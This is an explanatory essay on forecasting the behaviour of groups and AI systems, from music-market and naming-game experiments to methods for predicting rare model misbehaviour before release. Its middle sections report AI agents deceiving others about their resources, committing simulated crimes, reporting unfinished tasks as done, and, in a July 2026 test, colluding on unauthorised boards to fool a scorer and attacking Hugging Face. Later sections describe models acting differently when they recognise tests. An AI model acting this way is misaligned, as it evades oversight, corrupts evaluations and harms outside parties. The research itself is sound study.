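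Other guarantees use regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by repeating the best single move every round. A no-regret rule ensures that average regret per round shrinks to zero or below, whatever the other players do. In matching pennies, this is enough to predict the players' average earnings, whichever no-regret rules they use and even if their play is chaotic. Anna could always have earned at least zero by repeating whichever move Ben played more often, so under a no-regret rule her average winnings cannot settle below zero. The same is true of Ben, and since one player's winnings are the other's losses, both averages approach zero.

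In other games the guarantee can be much weaker. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* constructs no-regret rules that settle entirely on strictly dominated moves, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that average strategies may fail to approach the equilibrium when payoffs change in a repeating pattern, even if the equilibrium stays the same. In two-player games of this kind with a finite table of payoffs, average earnings still approach the average of the equilibrium values over one period, so a forecaster can predict average earnings without knowing how often the players will make each move.

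## What groups of people and AI agents did when they were run

The results about learning in games concern idealised players. A researcher can test how predictable an actual group is by setting up several copies of it, letting them run separately and comparing the outcomes. If the copies end alike, someone who has watched a few can predict the next one. Different outcomes mean that a description of the set-up is not enough for a forecast. Outside the laboratory, a market or an election runs only once, and an observer cannot tell from its outcome alone whether it could have gone another way.

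### Eight copies of a music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), built several copies of a small music market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and showed them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose which songs to hear, rated each one while it played, and could then download it.

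The researchers assigned the visitors at random. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest each belonged to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made the counts harder to ignore.

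The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. They measured unpredictability by averaging the gaps in a song's share between every pair of worlds. If a song got 1, 2 and 6 per cent of the downloads in three worlds, the gaps would be 1, 4 and 5 percentage points, and the average about 3.3.

A song's share differed more between the worlds with counts than between random halves of the group without counts, and the differences were larger in the second experiment. Success was also more unequal in every world with counts than in the group without them. Better songs did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 in quality but came first in one world and 40th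 in another.

A simple model shows how this can happen even when songs are equally good. Suppose there are two songs, each with a count that starts at one. Each visitor picks a song with probability proportional to its count, and the pick adds one to that count. If the first visitor picks song A, the second picks A with probability two thirds. After 1,000 visitors, every possible split is equally likely, so song A's share is between 47 and 53 per cent in only about 6 per cent of runs. If visitors ignored the counts and chose by tossing a fair coin, the share would be in that range in about 95 per cent of runs.

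Salganik and colleagues call the unpredictability in their markets "inherent" and argue that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. They are right about a forecaster who knows how good the songs are and what listeners are like on average, which is already more than a record company knows. Although the eight worlds had the same songs and starting counts, different people visited them in a different order, so the worlds began in the same macrostate but different microstates. Someone who knew every visitor's tastes, response to the counts and time of arrival could therefore have told the worlds apart, and might have predicted a different winner in each.

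*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 people, in which the researchers displayed the inverse of the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This did not happen to the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered, so quality limited the effect of the false signal.

### Language models that have to agree on a name

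Researchers can start any number of identical language models with empty memories, which they can't do with people. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) did this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using a naming game, a standard experiment on how groups arrive at a shared word.

Each group had 24 copies of one model. At every step, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt described its last five encounters but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group. No points depended on the whole group agreeing.

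The groups agreed on a letter anyway. With three of the four models tested, one letter had become dominant by the fifteenth round. The fourth and oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed.

Each model's groups settled on certain letters more often than would be expected if all ten were equally good, and the favoured letters differed between models. To test whether individual agents preferred those letters from the start, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and recorded thousands of first choices by single agents with empty memories. None of the four models showed a statistically significant preference, yet their groups still settled on one letter more often than the other.

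The researchers traced the bias in detail for one model, Llama 3.1. In its first encounter, an agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. After a match it nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. A clear difference between the letters appeared only in the third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, next chose M 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters in that history, the agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. The two percentages would have been equal if the agent had treated the letters alike.

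The preference was always part of the agent's rule, but it applied only to memories that the single-agent test had left out. As more agents acquired such memories, M succeeded in more encounters, and those successes led agents to choose M again.

Once a group had agreed on a letter, it usually kept to it. The researchers tried to overturn the agreement by adding agents that always played the other letter. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. But groups of Llama 3.1 agents that had settled on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any such agents. Controlled experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 per cent, so a forecaster who relied on that figure would have been badly wrong about some of the models.

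### Predicting the group from one member

Flint Ashery and colleagues concluded that collective bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. Three of the same researchers and a physicist then found a way to do it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, limited the game to two words and presented a single model with every memory an agent could have. They recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. An encounter has four possible outcomes and an agent remembers at most five encounters, so the number of possible memories is

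1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365.

With this table, the researchers could simulate groups of thousands of agents without running the language model again. The simulations closely matched games between actual models.

In one study, researchers tested eleven pairs of words on four models. In some cases the group strengthened its members' initial preference, and in others it reversed that preference or developed one that its members lacked. Single agents of all four models behaved almost alike when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups converged on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. For another pair, Llama groups reversed their members' initial preference only if they had at least six members.

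Larger groups were more predictable. As groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" grew, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and finally 100 per cent. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Flint and colleagues explain this with an equation for a group of unlimited size. Let *x*ₖ be the fraction of agents with memory *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Then

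d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts the agents that leave memory *k*, and the double sum counts those that arrive at it. Once all agents agree on either word, the equation predicts no further change. That agreement is stable if small departures from it die out. If agreement on only one word is stable, a large group will end on that word. If agreement on each word is stable, the outcome depends on where the group starts, and all these groups start with empty memories. For large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more", agreement on neither word is stable, which explains why they never agreed.

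The equation is a mean-field model, like the one that failed for the Game of Life because it treated neighbouring cells as independent. Treating agents as independent is nearly correct in the naming game when the group is large, because a program draws each pair at random from the whole group, so two agents that meet have almost independent histories.

The way agents meet may also explain why a larger group makes the naming game more predictable, although the music market remained unpredictable with thousands of visitors. Every later visitor to a music world saw totals that included the first few visitors' choices, so those accidental choices kept their influence. In a large naming game, thousands of pairs meet before any agent has much of a memory, and accidents in one pair tend to cancel out those in another.

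Predictable behaviour can still be harmful. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests of three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents that chose between two opinions. The chance that an agent adopted an opinion rose along an S-shaped curve as support for that opinion grew. The curve's two parameters are the strength of the majority's pull and the agent's own bias. In larger groups the pull stayed the same or grew slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. A larger group may therefore be slightly more likely to follow its majority to an opinion that its members would not favour alone.

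*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects to calling the naming results emergent, because the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied the same year that the models they asked took the game to have only two players. They also argued that knowing the game would not determine which of several equivalent letters a group should choose. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to use language models as stand-ins for people, but it matters less for prediction, because a habit learned from training data is still part of the agent's rule and is recorded in a table of the agent's responses.

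That table was possible because the agents had small memories. With ten words instead of two, an encounter would have 100 possible outcomes, and the table would need more than ten billion entries. Nobody could complete such a table for agents that read and write ordinary text.

### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers' employer, Emergence AI, placed ten AI agents in each of five copies of a simulated town. The town had more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, kept diaries, read live news and could use more than 120 software tools. They needed energy to survive, and they could change the town's rules or remove one another by a vote of 70 per cent. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding,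 but the agents had tools for stealing, punching and setting fires.

The five towns differed only in the language models behind their agents. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Each town was meant to run for 15 days. The counts of crimes (thefts, assaults and arson) below and the seven-day figure for GPT-5-mini come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

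| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The mixed town attracted the most attention because Claude agents committed crimes there after committing none in a town with only Claude agents. Emergence AI concluded that a safe agent can pick up unsafe norms from its neighbours. However, the mixed town's two Claude agents committed only three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Two Gemini agents committed 91 per cent of the town's crimes.

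The Claude agents also broke some rules in their own town. They repeatedly told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the town's ledger showed that they had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases, the most in any town, and excluded 11 further deceptions that were part of experiments the agents had declared. They confirmed no deceptions by Claude agents in the mixed town. At the all-Claude town's rate, the two Claude agents there would have produced between three and four, so the absence of confirmed cases could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that being in a mixed town made Claude agents behave worse in general.

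Grok agents changed more, and in the opposite direction. They broke the rules against theft, violence and arson in 4.6 per cent of their actions when living with only other Grok agents, and in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. An agent's neighbours are an input to its decision rule, as its memories were in the naming game, so testing a model only among copies of itself can overestimate or underestimate its rate of violations in a mixed group.

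It is hard to judge how much of this would happen again. The firm ran each configuration several times and reports that the general character of each town was the same every time, though the numbers varied. If so, someone who had watched one all-Grok town could have predicted the collapse of the next. But the researchers published figures from only one run per configuration, which they chose as representative, so outsiders cannot measure the variation as they can for the eight music worlds. For the mixed town, Emergence AI reports 352 crimes but Akkil and colleagues report 237, a difference that could come from different runs or different ways of counting.

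The firm also has a commercial interest in how people read the results. According to the technology news site Verdict, the firm builds agent systems for companies, and its chief executive used the study to argue that such systems need a separate layer of safeguards based on formal verification. Akkil and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they present their observations as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models.

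The five towns had visibly diverged within a week, which suggests that a town's fate may be predictable from its first days. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two of the towns were already dead by then and the researchers recorded no forecasts before seeing the outcomes. In the mixed town, crimes rose quickly and then levelled off, which the paper attributes to saturation or to growing restraint. According to the firm's account, the levelling off coincided with the deaths of seven of the ten agents. Projecting the early trend would therefore have given a wrong forecast, and a prediction that restraint would reduce the growth in crime might have seemed correct only because most of the agents had died.

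*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a less controlled trial. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with AI agents that had email accounts, chat access, stored memories and the ability to run commands on a computer. Some requests were harmless and others were meant to cause trouble. The paper documents eleven cases, in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or reported tasks as complete when they were not. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. Case studies like these show that such failures can happen, but not how often to expect them.

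### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them made contact on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models.

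The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They examined the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. There was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse it, and METR warns that those models were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that the text notes any other important removal.

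A fault in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Most of their joint work went into deceiving that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

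Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has described expecting something quite different before the investigation began.

| | What Cotra expected | What the investigators found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | A few agents that had broken out separately, or several helpers started by one agent | About 1,200 separate agents, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Communication | A garbled press report, or agents occasionally seeing one another's files | More than 70,000 messages and files on the main board |
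| Aim | Stealing the answers to the test | Mainly learning how to deceive the scorer |

The degree of cooperation was another surprise. Some agents assigned work to others, and one issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents also volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing but that would give the others useful information. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part.

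Cotra's expectations came after OpenAI had announced the attack, so they were not a forecast. This makes the errors more telling, because a specialist who knew about the attack, and roughly who had carried it out, was still wrong about its size and purpose.

Some parts of the event look much more predictable than others. About five hours before the main board appeared, agents had set up another, which attracted far less use. That two boards appeared within hours suggests that some board was likely to form under these conditions, but which one became the main board may have been as accidental as which song becomes a hit. Of the 533 agents that had been on the main board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, although they recognised that it lay outside their task. After watching the first hundred join, an observer could have predicted that most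 of the others would too.

The first step is the hardest to predict from tests of single agents. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A test of 100 agents would have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing this, but a run of 20,000 agents would have about an 86 per cent chance of producing at least one board. Even a very long series of tests would not show how an agent responds to a board full of others' messages, unless the testers had thought to supply one. As in the naming game, the behaviour that mattered depended on a situation agents encounter only in a group.

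### Naming a kind of failure and forecasting an event

The July attack is a clear case of collusion, in which AI agents cooperate when people do not want them to. Researchers had described this kind of failure well before July. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Lewis Hammond and several dozen co-authors published through the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025, distinguishes collusion from two other ways groups of AI agents can fail. They may come into conflict, or they may be unable to coordinate even though they share a goal.

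However, the report did not forecast the attack. A forecast needs an event and a date, and preferably a probability, so that people can later check it. For example, a forecast might give a 5 per cent chance that more than 100 agents from a single developer will jointly attack another company before the end of 2026. A list of possible failures has no date by which people can check it. A developer can use the list to decide what to look for, but not to judge whether to expect a failure this year or how many agents it will involve.

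California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". Its spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

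That reply amounts to a concession that the general kind of problem was known, and the state does not need to show much more. It has to show that, given what OpenAI knew, an attack of this general kind was likely enough to call for better precautions. It does not have to show that anyone could have predicted an attack by 700 agents on 11 July.

Warnings from OpenAI's own systems are better evidence for this claim than a general list of risks. METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If staff knew of the boards before July, they had good reason to expect more such behaviour. If they discovered the boards only while investigating the attack, their failing was that they had not monitored the agents closely enough to get that warning. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further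 allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. How far these incidents support the claim depends on how many came before the attack and how closely they resembled it.

It is hard to judge in hindsight whether an outcome was predictable. Salganik and colleagues observed that the more people knew about one another's choices, the more they appeared to agree, so a winning song's success looked predictable afterwards. The researchers could tell that it was not only by comparing the results with those of the other seven worlds. Nobody has rerun the events of July 2026. The earlier message boards are the nearest thing to a second run, and they make it credible that someone could have foreseen unauthorised cooperation among OpenAI's agents. It is much less credible that anyone could have predicted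 that the target would be Hugging Face, since the agents went there for clues about a check that did not exist.

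## Predicting one AI system from its behaviour, tests and internals

Most AI systems can face too many situations for a table of responses like the one for the naming game, so a forecaster needs another basis for predicting what a system will do in an untested situation. One possible basis is the system's goal.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky would guess that each player would make the move Yudkowsky himself thought best. He would therefore predict the same move for both in a given position, but would still expect Kasparov to win.

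This state of mind is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He once tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than ours, and an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play equally well by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move.

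A forecast of who will win a chess game can contain information that forecasts of the individual moves lack. Suppose a chess fan gives a probability to each move the chess program Deep Blue might make next, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The fan's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the fan should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move the fan thought unlikely, it has probably found something the fan overlooked, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

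Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn. To predict that they will reach the airport, he doesn't need to know where the drive starts, but he does need to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

Some readers objected that such forecasts have nothing to do with intelligence. One pointed out that a pinball takes an unpredictable path but ends up in the hole at the bottom. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* noted that about half of many coin tosses will be heads, although nobody can predict any one of them. In both cases, the probabilities of the individual steps are enough to work out the result, which is not true of Deep Blue. Another reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can predict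 when the heating will come on. This is a better comparison, because a thermostat responds to whatever disturbs the room, much as a friend driving to the airport will find another route if roadworks close the usual one. A pinball does not adjust in this way, and stops somewhere else if something blocks the hole.

A forecast based on a system's goal fails if the forecaster is wrong about the goal or the system is not capable enough to achieve it. The method is weaker for groups of competing agents, because knowing that two equally strong players both want to win doesn't help anyone predict the winner. It also leaves out everything except the goal. Yudkowsky could not infer from his friend's goal that his friend would obey the speed limit, and knowing that OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test in July 2026 would not have let anyone predict that they would attack another company. More capable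 systems have more ways to reach a goal, including ways people would object to.

### Two world models that fit the same behaviour

A system's choices depend on its goal and on what it expects each choice to lead to, so an observer who knows only the goal may predict them wrongly. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how well an observer can predict an AI's choices in a new environment after watching it in an old one. They assume that the AI has a world model, a set of cause-and-effect rules that gives the probabilities of each decision's results, and that it chooses whatever does best according to that model. They also assume that these probabilities are correct for every decision in the old environment. The observer sees the AI's decisions and their results but not the model.

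The AI is weakly predictable in the new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The observer can rule out a decision if no world model that fits the data makes it the best one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works, and its developers now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer cannot see. The table gives two world models the AI might have.

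| Patient type | Blood pressure without the second drug | Who recovers without it (both models) | Who recovers with it, first model | Who recovers with it, second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Good | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Bad | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Bad | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Good | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Bad | Neither | B only | A only |
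| Share who recover | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

Without the second drug, the two models agree completely. With it, they still agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is good anyway, but they differ about types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen how these patients respond when their blood pressure is good. For patients on the second drug, an AI with the first model would choose B and an AI with the second would choose A. More data from the old environment could not help the observer tell which model the AI has.

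Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. If the AI chooses without first learning anything about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment A exactly when

*P*_B(good blood pressure and recovery) > *P*_A(good blood pressure and recovery) + *P*_A(bad blood pressure),

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the probabilities in the old environment under each treatment. The left side is the worst case for B, in which no patient with bad blood pressure would recover on B after taking the second drug. The right side is the best case for A, in which all of them would recover on A. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out A. The same test for ruling out B compares 0.2 with 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so it fails too.

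The test is easier to pass if the new situation was already common in the old environment. Suppose 90 per cent of patients had good blood pressure, and the share of all patients who had good blood pressure and recovered was 70 per cent on B and 20 per cent on A. The worst case for B would then be 70 per cent and the best case for A 30 per cent. The observer could rule out A, and since there are only two treatments, the AI would be strongly predictable.

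Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the range of possible models further. But if the observer and the AI know only which variables will change, and not how, no amount of data on past behaviour rules out any decision. Knowing something about the new environment helps a little. In one version of the example, the AI moves to a new population, where the share of patients with a given blood pressure is 90 per cent instead of 40. The observer learns more about the AI's preferences, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

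These results also depend on the observer knowing what the AI is trying to maximise. An AI trained to improve a health measurement may have learned to pursue something that is only correlated with it. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can still draw some conclusions if the two are closely related in a known way. An observer who knows nothing about how they are related can conclude nothing about the AI's choices in the new environment.

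### Recovering a world model from a policy

An observer can learn much more by giving the agent new goals than by only watching it pursue one. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its next action for every history and goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that a policy can contain an accurate model of the agent's environment, which an observer can extract.

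One method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and notes which it pursues. In a simplified example, a door opens 70 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. The observer asks the robot to bet on whether the door will open more than *r* times or at most *r* times in the next 100 pushes. A perfect robot takes the first bet when *r* is 69 and the second when *r* is 70. By trying different values of *r*, the observer can find out roughly how often the door opens without pushing it.

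The theorem covers agents that can achieve any goal made up of at most *n* steps, with a success rate at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the observer's estimate of it is wrong by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For an event with a probability of one half, the behaviour of a perfect agent that can handle goals of 51 steps reveals that probability with an error of at most 0.1. If the agent can handle 201 steps, the error is at most 0.05. An agent with only half the best possible success rate would need to handle 401 steps to guarantee an error of at most 0.05. A less reliable agent can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long goals. An agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action reveals nothing about these probabilities, even if it chooses perfectly.

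Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem requires the agent to see the whole state of its environment, which few real systems do. The model it recovers describes how the environment works, to within the stated error, and may not be what the agent uses to make decisions. Richens and colleagues can recover something like the agent's own model only by assuming that the agent has one and acts almost consistently with it.

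Even a perfectly recovered model of this kind would not settle the medical example, because it would give the probability of each combination of blood pressure and recovery under each treatment, and both world models give the same probabilities. Richens and colleagues argue more generally that an agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events affects the other, but needs to know this to adapt to a changed environment. The observer also needs to know this, or to see what the AI does when someone gives the second drug.

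### Estimating rare behaviour from small tests

Developers usually test a large language model by giving it many prompts and counting how often it misbehaves, rather than by trying to recover a world model from it. A small test can easily miss rare behaviour that will appear many times a day once the model is widely used.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast rare behaviours before they appear in a test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's reply shows the behaviour. A query that has only produced refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the forecaster needs to know how high these will be in a much larger set of queries.

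Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows the pattern

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *c* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 100,000 should have a probability of about 10^(−1.8), or nearly 2 per cent. A developer could therefore expect trouble from a test in which the model had never misbehaved.

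They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated queries for each. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. Many small risks can also add up to a high overall risk, even when no single query is dangerous.

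Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, far short of the billions that popular models receive. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and people who want harmful answers reword their queries when one attempt fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful query without changing its meaning can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates depended heavily on the kind of prompt as well as the model.

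Other researchers are trying to estimate even smaller probabilities. A tester would need about three billion samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion reply at least once. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that divides the route to such an event into levels. If one case in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through nine levels, the event has a probability of one in a billion, but the tester only has to estimate nine probabilities of one in ten. *PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses the problem of finding likely examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can see what it would look like before it happens.

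### Replaying real conversations before a release

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to avoid the problem of unrealistic prompts by using real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that showed a kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. Once the model was released, they measured the actual rate in the same way.

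Researchers tested forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in several versions of GPT-5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent of the time for misbehaviour involving disallowed content. Forecasts based on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were right only 54 per cent of the time.

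However, a simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially. Developers most need to know about these cases, but nobody knows in advance which they will be. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the actual rates, but they had updated the method after GPT-5.4's release.

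The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The error arose mainly because the simulated system differed from the live one. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The rest of the error came from changes in what users asked.

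Realistic prompts are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. This matters because language models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the examples from every kind of traditional test, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, repeating the test gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested but doesn't show how it will behave in real use.

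Agents that use software tools are harder to simulate, because a tool's response may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model use the live tools could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Without extra information, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

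A simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. The main forecasts also cover only a single reply. Simulating more turns did not clearly improve the forecasts for ordinary chats, but it may matter much more for agents that exchange thousands of messages, as the agents did in July 2026.

### Loss, test scores and sudden abilities

Developers also want to forecast what a larger model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They are best at forecasting its loss, which measures its error in predicting the next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase in computing. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth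 of the computing.

Success at particular tasks is harder to forecast. OpenAI correctly forecast how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But at judging whether a past bet had been wise, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues listed many tasks at which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

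Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the task. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

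| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement on single tokens therefore looks like a sudden jump in correct answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the scores of GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. In a large collection of tasks, they found that more than 92 per cent of the reported sudden abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

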